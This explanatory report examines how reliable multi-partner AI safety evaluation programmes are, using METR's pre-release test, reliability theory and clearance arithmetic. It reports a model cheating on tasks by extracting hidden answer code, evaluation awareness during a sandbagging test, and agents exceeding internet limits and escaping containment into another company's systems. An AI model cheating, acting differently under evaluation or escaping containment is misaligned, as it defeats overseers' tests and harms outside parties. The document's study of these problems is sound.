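# Reliability of AI safety and oversight programmes run by many partners

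## How safety programmes with many partners work

A multi-partner AI safety programme tests, evaluates or oversees AI systems, and its result depends on work by several legally separate organisations. A typical example is a test before release. A developer, the company that trains an AI model, suspects that a new model could help someone break into computer networks or make a pathogen, so it asks other organisations to find out how much the model could help. These outside evaluators include nonprofits, contracted firms and government institutes. Auditors, who check a developer's claims and practices against a standard, and regulators, who enforce the law, have played a smaller part so far.

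Reliability is the probability that a programme does its stated job when it is needed. A programme meant to detect dangerous capabilities is 90% reliable if it would detect them in nine of every ten models that have them. An interface is a point where work, information or responsibility passes from one organisation to another, and it can be as small as a login, a setup guide or a draft sent for approval. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A company that publishes its test results is accountable only if someone else can act on them.

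### One test from start to finish

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do without human help, published an account of its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR is frank about what went wrong, which makes the account a good one to follow.

Such a test starts with the claim that its result should support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a model can do at its best, claims about how well its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models, because each needs a different setup. METR set out to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do and gave less attention to whether it would misbehave. The result provided evidence about whether the model reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI had set in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

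The parties then agree a contract. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with testers. Under these agreements, testers may use their results for non-commercial research and publication, but OpenAI must first approve the text in writing. Anything an unreleased model produces during testing is OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that no payment depends on the findings. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and tokens, the units of text by which they measure use.

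Next, the developer gives the evaluator access. OpenAI let METR send requests to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, apparently one with its safeguards off. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI also provided a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had used in an earlier risk study.

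The evaluator prepares the test environment: the tasks, the computers the model may act on, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. These choices affect the score a good deal. OpenAI cites a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score therefore depends on both the model and the setup, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell how much each contributed.

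GPT-5.6 Sol worked through METR's suite of software tasks, which is used to estimate a model's "time horizon". This is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Someone then has to review the logs to see how the model succeeded. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

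The review affected the result more than anything else in the test. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Human review had also cut an earlier estimate for another model, GPT-5.4, from roughly 13 hours to about 6, according to OpenAI.

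In its report, METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This approach is reasonable, but it makes the outside opinion depend partly on the developer's own numbers.

The developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations among many inputs to the company's risk assessment, along with outside research, expert consultation and monitoring after release. Nothing in the arrangement METR describes gave METR the power to hold back a release.

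In the last step, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Developers also summarise outside tests in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

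Government institutes can test the same models under their own agreements. The American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 that cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). METR mentions no regulator or auditor in its account of the GPT-5.6 Sol test.

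### Why developers use partners

Safety programmes use many partners partly because the work requires varied skills. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, and few organisations have specialists in all of these. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies scheming (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions), also argues that because detecting scheming doesn't help a company sell its product, it is more efficient for one outside group to gather the experts and spread their work over several developers. Apollo acknowledges that this works only if outside assessment becomes the norm.

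Outsiders also bring different tests. A developer that writes every test itself will tend to miss whatever its staff didn't think of, and its model may have been trained on the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators therefore need to keep their held-out test questions secret from the developer, just as the developer needs to protect its model. Both needs are legitimate, but they make it harder to combine the partners' work.

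Outside evaluators also bring independence, since they have less reason than the developer to want a system to pass. They can inspect confidential material and publish only their conclusions, which gives the public some reason to believe the results without revealing the details to competitors. The terms of the contract and the way the evaluator is chosen may reduce this independence.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that developers may lack the data or expertise for tests in classified areas. A government can supply both. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the American tests would take place in classified environments. However, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page of the US standards agency that houses the centre, states that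 the centre leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The classified tests presumably need those agencies too, so what looks from outside like one government partner would be several.

Outside partners are poorly suited to running some tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if an attacker retrained it. Few outside groups had the computing infrastructure to find out, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to criticise its methods over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for the recommendations it rejected. The reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's account of how the experiments ran.

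### Three jobs that can fail separately

A programme that runs a safety test has to deliver it on time, find the hazard if there is one, and keep the test itself from doing harm. Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others, so it is unclear what people mean when they say only that a test succeeded or failed.

Outside evaluators currently have little time to test models before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release and received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time it had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that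 outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Some evaluators want outside testing to take place during training, rather than for longer before release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm.

A test finished on time can still miss the hazard. METR finished its work on GPT-5.6 Sol without a usable measurement of what it set out to measure. Money is one obstacle. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's view that low-budget evaluations can understate what a model can do. Realistic tests are also expensive. One tester told Axios that a single zero-day, a software flaw its maker doesn't yet know about, can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and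 North Korean governments.

More money won't help if the model behaves differently under test. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. It told the model in effect that high scores might lead its developer to block its release, and the model answered correctly anyway. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an evaluation, against 0% in the comparison samples. The reasoning is much less reassuring than the answers, and an evaluator without access to it would have seen only the answers. Missed hazards are also hard to count, because a test that misses one looks the same at the time as a test of a harmless model.

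Tests of dangerous capabilities are hard to keep safe because a good test needs a model that is free to use the capability. Evaluators switch off safeguards and sometimes allow internet access, since a real attacker would have it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted on the public internet beyond the intended limits during cyber tests at two of its outside partners, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular. Settings that make a hazard easier to find can also make the test harder to contain, and a shorter schedule leaves less time to check for hazards or check containment.

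### The field in late 2026

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of "a few dozens" of organisations worldwide. The best-known evaluators are mostly nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and nobody has settled who should pay for them as demand grows. Donors support METR, while other evaluators take fees from the developers whose models they test. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls the fee arrangement brittle because a small assessor can come to depend on one client.

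Most of this work needs the developer's consent. METR's website lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. An outside evaluator can test a closed model before release only if the developer provides access.

Evaluators have begun to examine whole companies as well as single models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically suits the risk of misbehaving models better than checking models at each public release. Embedded evaluators go further by placing staff inside the developer, with access to internal systems. Anthropic announced such an arrangement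 with the consulting firm Accenture in September, and OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best funded of the government bodies, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The October budget added £120 million, plus £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The American centre, known as CAISI until the government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its official vocabulary, has far less. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, while Mint's *AI oversight* gives $10 million a year. The centre has agreements with five developers, including revised versions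 of its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials onto its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report in The Information.

Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which develops common measurement methods. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the network began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has since shifted its focus to the science of evaluation.

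Nearly all of this is voluntary. The American centre works through voluntary agreements. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, includes a promise of an outside auditor or evaluator but has no legal force. NPR found no law in force that requires developers to use third-party evaluators, and reported that the European Union's AI Act recommends them but does not require them. The Act's Code of Practice goes further by setting out situations that call for an independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie note, but developers choose whether to sign it.

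## Whether many organisations can be reliable together

Researchers who study hazardous industries have argued for about forty years over whether good organisation can prevent serious accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it could, after observing organisations that ran dangerous operations for long periods with very few accidents. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, thought that some technologies would produce serious accidents however well people ran them. Both sides wrote mainly about single organisations. A safety test that passes between a developer, a nonprofit and a government institute is a harder case. A smaller body of research on power grids, phone networks and emergency services is closer to that case.

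### The Berkeley studies

PSNet's patient safety primer *High Reliability* (2019) defines a high-reliability organisation as one that works in a complex and hazardous field for long periods without a serious accident. The idea comes from a project that Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. They looked for organisations that seemed likely to fail but hadn't, and chose three: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the work began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organisations felt that they faced the same challenges.

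The researchers then carried out intensive case studies. Formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use, because nobody yet knew enough about such organisations to write good questions. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, argues that this ethnographic approach, studying people closely in their normal work, revived research on high-risk organisations. The group saw how the organisations worked at the time but learned little about how they had come to work that way. Roberts notes that each had taken many years to reach that level of reliability. For example, American air safety law dates from 1926, and early controllers followed aircraft with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights.

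In routine operations, orders came down the hierarchy, but when the pace rose or something went wrong, decisions moved to the people who knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Managers watched their subordinates' decisions and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. Staff trained continuously, partly to learn the system and partly to build trust in one another. They sent safety-critical messages through several channels, and a nuclear-powered carrier had 20 kinds of communication device, from radios to sound-powered phones. Carriers also used a "buddy system", in which one crew member watched what another was doing.

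In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reduced such findings to five habits, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises for computer scientists:

- Staff are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses, and they treat a quiet period as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They are reluctant to simplify, so they keep several kinds of expert at hand and hold frequent adversarial reviews.
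- A small group always has a current picture of the whole operation.
- Teams practise improvising, including with people they haven't worked with before.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly spreads widely instead of following one fixed reporting path.

Sutcliffe treats these habits as work that an organisation must do continually. A single employer can at least arrange for this work, since it controls the training, the ranks and the right to stop.

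### Perrow's argument and Sagan's near misses

Perrow formed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her co-authors explain and criticise it in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009). His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Small, local failures happen in every system.
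2. In some systems, the parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot follow at the time. Perrow calls this interactive complexity.
3. Some systems are also tightly coupled, which means that a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.
4. In a system with both properties, operators have too little time and understanding to stop every small failure from spreading.
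5. Backup devices can't solve the problem, because they add complexity of their own, a point that the political scientist Scott Sagan also makes.

A small failure will therefore sooner or later grow into an accident of the whole system, which Perrow calls a "normal accident". At Three Mile Island, for example, a relief valve stuck open, and the control room then received confusing and partly contradictory readings (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, 2026). The operators acted on a mistaken idea of what was happening inside the reactor.

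Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling make a design riskier, but they object that Perrow assigned these properties to whole industries and that his ratings don't match the accident records. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years and commercial aircraft crashed very rarely. He put manufacturing at the safe end, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred an industry's coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, which would make his theory partly circular.

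Sagan examined the handling of nuclear weapons and found a series of alarming near misses. Leveson and colleagues count him on Perrow's side, but point out that his evidence supports either view. The near misses could mean that the world was lucky, or that the defences were good enough to stop every mistake in time. To decide, one would need to know whether a planned safeguard stopped the mistake in each case or something else happened to stop it.

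The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of an accidental detonation had been 1% each year, independently of the other years, the chance of 60 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. At 5% a year, it would be nearly 5%. Sixty years without a detonation are therefore strong evidence against a high accident rate, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1% a year, which few people would accept for a nuclear weapon. An accident can be inevitable in Perrow's sense and still be so rare that a whole generation of operators never sees one.

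### From one organisation to many

Nobody can order every partner in a multi-partner programme to watch another, as an aircraft carrier's captain can order one sailor to watch another. Each partner trains its own staff, pays its own bills and has its own view of which risks are worth taking.

The Berkeley group knew it had not studied this problem. Roberts writes that the project studied units of larger organisations, such as flight operations on a carrier, and that research on linked organisations remains scarce because it is expensive and needs large teams from several disciplines. Even Diablo Canyon was closely tied to its owner, a state regulator and local politics. She wants more attention paid to organisations that help others to fail or fail alongside them, and gives BP and the Deepwater Horizon rig as an example. Eleven men died on the rig in 2010, and more than four million barrels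 of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico.

De Bruijne, in *Networked reliability* (2007), collects four reasons why a network should be harder to keep reliable than a single organisation:

- The members have competing interests, and what pays for one of them may harm the reliability of the whole.
- Information is unevenly spread, so members have to keep negotiating and telling each other things that colleagues in one organisation would share as a matter of course.
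- Complex technologies pull decisions towards the centre, which makes management easier but takes away local freedom to act. If responsibility is spread out instead, each member may leave the work to the others.
- Problems move around the network, so a risk that one member has dealt with may come up again at another.

He adds a warning from Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld that differing points of view, which help a single organisation notice trouble, can make incidents more likely when the people who hold them work for different organisations. This matters for AI evaluation, where outsiders are used partly because they see things differently.

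Martha Grabowski and Roberts were among the first to ask what might make up for the unity lost when separate, distributed organisations carry out a shared task. Their *Risk Mitigation in Virtual Organizations* (1999) calls these arrangements "virtual organisations" and identifies four things that members can work on: organisational structure, communication, shared culture and trust in one another. The paper draws on earlier research into conventional and high-reliability organisations and ends with a research agenda, so these are well-informed hypotheses. Fieldwork is needed to find out whether real networks stay reliable.

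### Networks that kept working

From the 1980s, governments broke up many state-owned utilities and opened them to competition. Services that a single monopoly had run in their entirety now depended on many firms with different owners. De Bruijne draws on several field studies of the results in water, electricity and mobile phones. The researchers conducted more than 130 interviews, read the literature and spent long periods observing control rooms. The participants included the operator of California's electricity grid and the Dutch phone company KPN Mobile.

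De Bruijne listed nine conditions that earlier researchers associated with high reliability. The break-up of the utilities weakened all nine. The people responsible for keeping the service running lost information and lost control over important parts of the system. Reliability stayed more or less as high as before, although under the old theory it should have fallen. De Bruijne concludes that networks rely on altered versions of the conditions.

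| Condition | In a single organisation | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to reliability | Part of the organisation's mission and goals | Held by the professionals who run the service |
| Technical performance | High at all times | High when a threat to the system arises |
| Flexibility and redundancy | Built into the structure | Found in how operators manage the system, with several routes to the same result |
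| Responsibility and accountability | Strong | Strong, through formal rules and through peers and profession |
| Decision-making | Flexible inside the organisation | Flexible inside and across organisations |
| Search for improvement | Continual | Continual but short-term |
| Trading reliability for other goals | Ruled out | Partly allowed, except during a live threat |
| Culture of reliability | Belongs to the organisation | Belongs to the profession |
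| Outside groups with credible, timely information | Strong presence | Strong presence |

The old monopolies planned for foreseeable trouble, while operators in the networks dealt with more of it as it happened. They brought specialists into the control room when conditions became unstable and talked informally with their counterparts at other firms. De Bruijne calls this "real-time" management and says it leaves a smaller margin for error than the old way did. His paper gives no outage figures, so a reader can't tell what "more or less" means in numbers.

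Emery Roe and Paul Schulman, who took part in the same line of research, have since argued that reliability is increasingly a property of a network of organisations. As Roberts summarises their chapter, they object to judging every system by one standard. Some events, such as a release of radioactive material, must never happen. Operators should avoid others, such as foreseeable errors. Power cuts are inevitable, so the standard for them is how quickly service returns. Roe and Schulman would also follow a system over generations, through disruption, failure and recovery as well as normal operation.

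Emergency services are closer to voluntary cooperation. Berthod, Grothe-Hammer and Sydow (2015) did an ethnographic study of a fire and emergency service that was good at coordinating large events with many other organisations. In *From high-reliability organizations to high-reliability networks*, Berthod, Grothe-Hammer and colleagues (2017) then examined emergency management in a large German city, using two years of interviews and direct observation. They found that the way the network was run shifted between an assertive mode and a supportive one. Its members also maintained "latent ties", dormant relationships they could call on in an emergency, which left them better prepared for the unexpected. The 2017 study covers only one city, and the city's fire service has public authority that no AI evaluator has.

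Both the grid operators and the German fire service had people on duty who could follow events across organisations and call for help in time. The fire service could also practise on large public events, which happen often and usually end well.

### Objections to the evidence

The Berkeley researchers chose their cases because those organisations had succeeded, and Roberts concedes that most later work does the same. Studying only successes can't show that failed organisations did anything different. That would require studying organisations that ran equally hazardous operations and had accidents, to see whether they had the same habits. De Bruijne says high-reliability theory falls short of a causal theory, and his own results add to the problem. If networks stayed reliable after all nine conditions had weakened, at least some of the conditions can't have been necessary in their original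 form.

Researchers also don't agree on what they are measuring. In 1993 Rochlin proposed six criteria for a high-reliability organisation. Among other things, the organisation must stay reliable to be allowed to continue, cannot easily trade safety for capacity, and cannot learn by ordinary trial and error, because the first error might leave no chance to try again. These criteria mostly describe the demands on an organisation. An organisation could face all those demands and fail to meet them, so the criteria identify a kind of organisation but don't measure its reliability. Weick has complained that the label has become a catchword that makes thinking seem unnecessary.

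Leveson and colleagues also object that the Berkeley cases never tested Perrow's theory. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited and controlled each hand-off between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it mattered. The researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews had many ways to delay or divert a plane. On this view, the Berkeley group credited people's habits with much that the design had achieved. The point is persuasive, and it is hopeful for anyone planning a new programme, because designers can often choose how tightly to couple its parts.

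Leveson's own theory treats safety as a property of a whole system. An aircraft part can work as specified and still contribute to a crash if the specification was wrong for the conditions or two sound parts interact badly. She told the trade magazine *Control* that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI and begins with her claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An evaluation programme could test every model before public release, as it was set up to do, and still leave people unsafe if the serious harm came from models in use inside the developer.

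Leveson studies the safety control structure, meaning all the people, rules and institutions that keep a process within safe limits. Dobbe lists what anyone in control of a process needs: a goal, the power to act on the process, a way to observe its state and a model of how it behaves. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had a goal and a good view of the model, but it lacked a firm understanding of the results and had no power over the release. However well METR did its work, it could only inform OpenAI, which had that power.

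*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) goes further and argues that the Berkeley conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The evidence from health care is inconclusive. Hospitals have taken an interest in high-reliability practices, and *Safety III*, which prefers the systems approach, finds that American efforts since 1999 have done little to reduce preventable harm outside a few areas. This is weak evidence against the practices unless we know how fully hospitals adopted them. The systems approach also has a measurement problem, because two competent analysts can map the same organisation differently and list different hazards.

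### Which conditions hold for AI tests

Some writers on AI have borrowed from this research with few reservations. Dietterich wanted every human team that uses AI in a high-risk setting to form a high-reliability organisation with its software, and he opposed using AI where that was impossible. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code for researchers that adopts the same principles and invites outside audits and criticism. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars who look to nuclear power and aviation for lessons on domestic AI regulation are mostly optimistic that proven frameworks can apply to AI. How much of these frameworks applies depends on whether AI tests resemble the work they were developed for.

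Air traffic controllers know what they have to prevent, and AI evaluators know this for some hazards. Evaluators can divide an attack on a computer network into steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and decades of records. According to Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, there is no accepted way to divide a loss of control into steps, and no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate. They use the term for a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes to a company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. Worrying about failure still makes sense here, but evaluators have few failures to study.

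AI technology also keeps changing, whereas Leveson and colleagues list stable technical processes among the features of the Berkeley organisations. Barkett and colleagues point out that Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when it certified the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. They contrast this with AI developers, which are young companies working on systems that are harder to understand. Outside evaluators have had even less practice, and METR's 15 evaluations are too few to establish a good record. A programme that failed one time in ten would show no failures in 15 tests about a fifth of the time, even if somebody noticed every failure that occurred.

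Often nobody would notice if an evaluator missed a hazard. Rochlin's criteria, however, assume that people notice and criticise a drop in service or safety almost immediately. That is true of a power cut, but a missed hazard can stay hidden until someone misuses the model or it misbehaves. De Bruijne's networks stayed reliable by reacting quickly to visible trouble, so his findings offer little reassurance about this part of an evaluator's job. Barkett and colleagues also argue that each model released without a disaster makes it harder to insist on stricter tests for the next, just as each safe shuttle flight with damaged seals made the next launch easier to approve before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986.

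Keeping a test contained is a different problem, and the research on networks fits it better. An AI agent that leaves its test environment produces network traffic and log entries, which staff can watch as it happens, but speed is a problem. Carlucci and colleagues found a 30-minute monitoring delay in the public material on developers' controls, and they question whether that is quick enough given how fast agents act. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation chained several exploits, escaped containment and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. The test's designers had not planned for that chain of exploits, and it spread into another organisation, so the incident looks much more like the kind of accident Perrow described than a missed hazard does.

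Safety does not clearly take priority over output in AI development, whereas even in de Bruijne's networks, operators stopped trading reliability for other goals once a live threat appeared. Barkett and colleagues argue that competition between developers, and between the United States and China, has reversed the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution must now show that a release is dangerous. Part of their evidence is that safety researchers have publicly resigned over their employers' priorities. These resignations show that the conflict exists, but not how often developers put output ahead of safety. Their method also mirrors the Berkeley group's, as they study three disasters, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They acknowledge that such cases show how organisations drift towards failure, but not how often they end up failing. They also cite a review of 33 studies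 that found similar pressures in all five industries it covered.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the systems view of AI to tests. A model's score on a safety benchmark describes one component, and they argue that no such score can establish that the system around it is safe. They recommend senior safety posts, honest reviews after near misses and a place for habitual doubters. They dismiss speculation about catastrophes from future AI, and their examples concern systems already in use, such as software that underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Their argument about components still applies to dangerous-capability tests.

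Gaps appear in a developer's own controls before any partner is involved. Carlucci and colleagues pieced together a typical developer's control structure from published safety policies, other company documents and laws. These sources describe technical safeguards such as access controls and code review in some detail, but not who would assess catastrophic risk, report incidents, maintain the access policy or order a pause. They identify someone who can widen a model's use inside the company, but not anyone who can narrow it. Developers may well have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly. But an outside evaluator with an urgent finding needs to know who can act on it, and the public documents don't identify that person.

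Air traffic control suggests that partners could loosen the coupling in their own programme without waiting for better theory. For instance, they could keep test networks apart from the internet where the test allows it, or leave enough time between the last result and the release for a bad result to change the decision. SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra, which left little time for that. Leveson and colleagues warn that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. In AI testing, looser coupling would mean later releases and less realistic tests, and the developer would have to agree to both.

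## How each required agreement lowers the chance of success

A programme run by several organisations needs their consent at almost every step, in the form of a signed contract, a login, permission to read internal documents, or approval of the text before publication. Each of these is a clearance, meaning an agreement the programme must get from one partner before it can continue. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky argued that the number of clearances alone can make a programme fail even when hardly anyone opposes it. Their example was a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, and they based their argument on multiplying together the chances of obtaining each clearance. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on what one assumes about refusals.

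### The Oakland jobs programme

The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency founded in 1965, wanted to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland. It planned to fund a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire. Funding was available, local leaders seemed to favour the plan, and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened in Oakland (O'Toole, *The EDA in Oakland*, 2011).

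Pressman and Wildavsky put the failure down to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". The EDA needed approvals from many participants, who then had to stick to what they had agreed. They called this the complexity of joint action. They counted 30 decision points, which together required 70 clearances.

By the end of 1972 the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in Oakland, according to the economist William Miernyk's *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* (1977), and Pressman and Wildavsky considered only one small project, a health centre in West Oakland, a success. Few of the unemployed had the skills for the planned jobs, so the programme also needed to train them, which added the Department of Labor as another partner. The EDA set up a special task force to speed up the work, but the agency's staff in Washington apparently didn't share the task force's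 urgency, and Miernyk found no evidence that it made the work go faster.

Oakland's mayor, John Reading, disputed that the programme had failed, saying that the new terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minority workers. Miernyk could not settle the matter, because the regular employment figures covered five counties together. He also thought that the EDA had chosen a very difficult target. Clearances are therefore one of several possible causes, and the Oakland case alone isn't enough to determine how much of the trouble they explain. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky told the story first and fitted the theory to it afterwards.

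### The multiplication

Suppose a programme needs *n* clearances, and the chance of getting each one is *p*. If the partners decide independently, so that one partner's answer makes no other answer more or less likely, the chance of getting them all is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of success = *p*ⁿ

With 70 clearances at *p* = 0.99, the chance of success is about 0.49. At 0.95 it is about 0.03, and at 0.80 it is about one in six million. Partners who say yes 95 times out of 100 would seem very cooperative, but the programme would still almost certainly fail. At 0.80, just four clearances bring the chance below half. To have a 90% chance of success, a programme with 70 clearances would need *p* to be about 0.9985.

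Besides independence, these results assume that every clearance is essential, that there is only one chance to obtain each one, and that a refusal is final. They also depend on whether one counts decision points or clearances. If *p* is 0.95 for each of Oakland's 30 decision points, the chance of success is about 21%, but if it is 0.95 for each of the 70 clearances, the chance is about 3%. Both calculations describe the same events, so *p* has to be set for the unit being counted, and nobody measured it for either unit. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, looked for evidence behind the probabilities and found none. He concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation.

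The formula also predicts far too much failure. Governments do finish programmes that need dozens of approvals, but the formula implies that they would hardly ever do so at any plausible value of *p*.

### What happens after a refusal

Elinor Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, kept the probability theory but changed the assumptions. People who want a programme to work don't give up at the first refusal. She discusses four things they can do: ask again, combine several clearances into a package, use early agreements to win later ones, and cut the policy down until partners will accept it.

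Asking again greatly raises the chance of success. If a partner has a 0.80 chance of granting each request and the programme may ask three times, a clearance fails only if all three requests fail. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so each clearance has a 0.992 chance of success. The chance that all 70 clearances succeed is about 0.57.

| Chance that one request succeeds | 70 clearances, one request each | Up to two requests each | Up to three requests each |
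|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | One in six million | 0.06 | 0.57 |

This result depends on the second and third requests being as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable if the partner refused because the right person was on holiday, but not if its lawyers have a rule against what was requested. Suppose that, at a success rate of 0.80, half of the refusals are firm, so that one clearance in ten will never come. However often the programme asks, its chance of getting all 70 clearances can't rise above 0.90 to the power of 70, or about one in 1,600. Even if only one clearance in a hundred meets a firm refusal, the chance can't rise above 49%. Programme planners should therefore find out early which partners have a fixed objection, since asking again will overcome most other refusals.

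Combining clearances into packages helps when a package includes something the partner wants enough to accept an item it would have refused by itself. If 70 clearances are combined into ten packages of seven, and each package has a 0.95 chance of agreement, the joint chance is about 60%. But if a partner judges each item separately and rejects the package over a single objection, the chance per package is 0.95 to the power of seven, and the overall chance is the same 3% as without packages.

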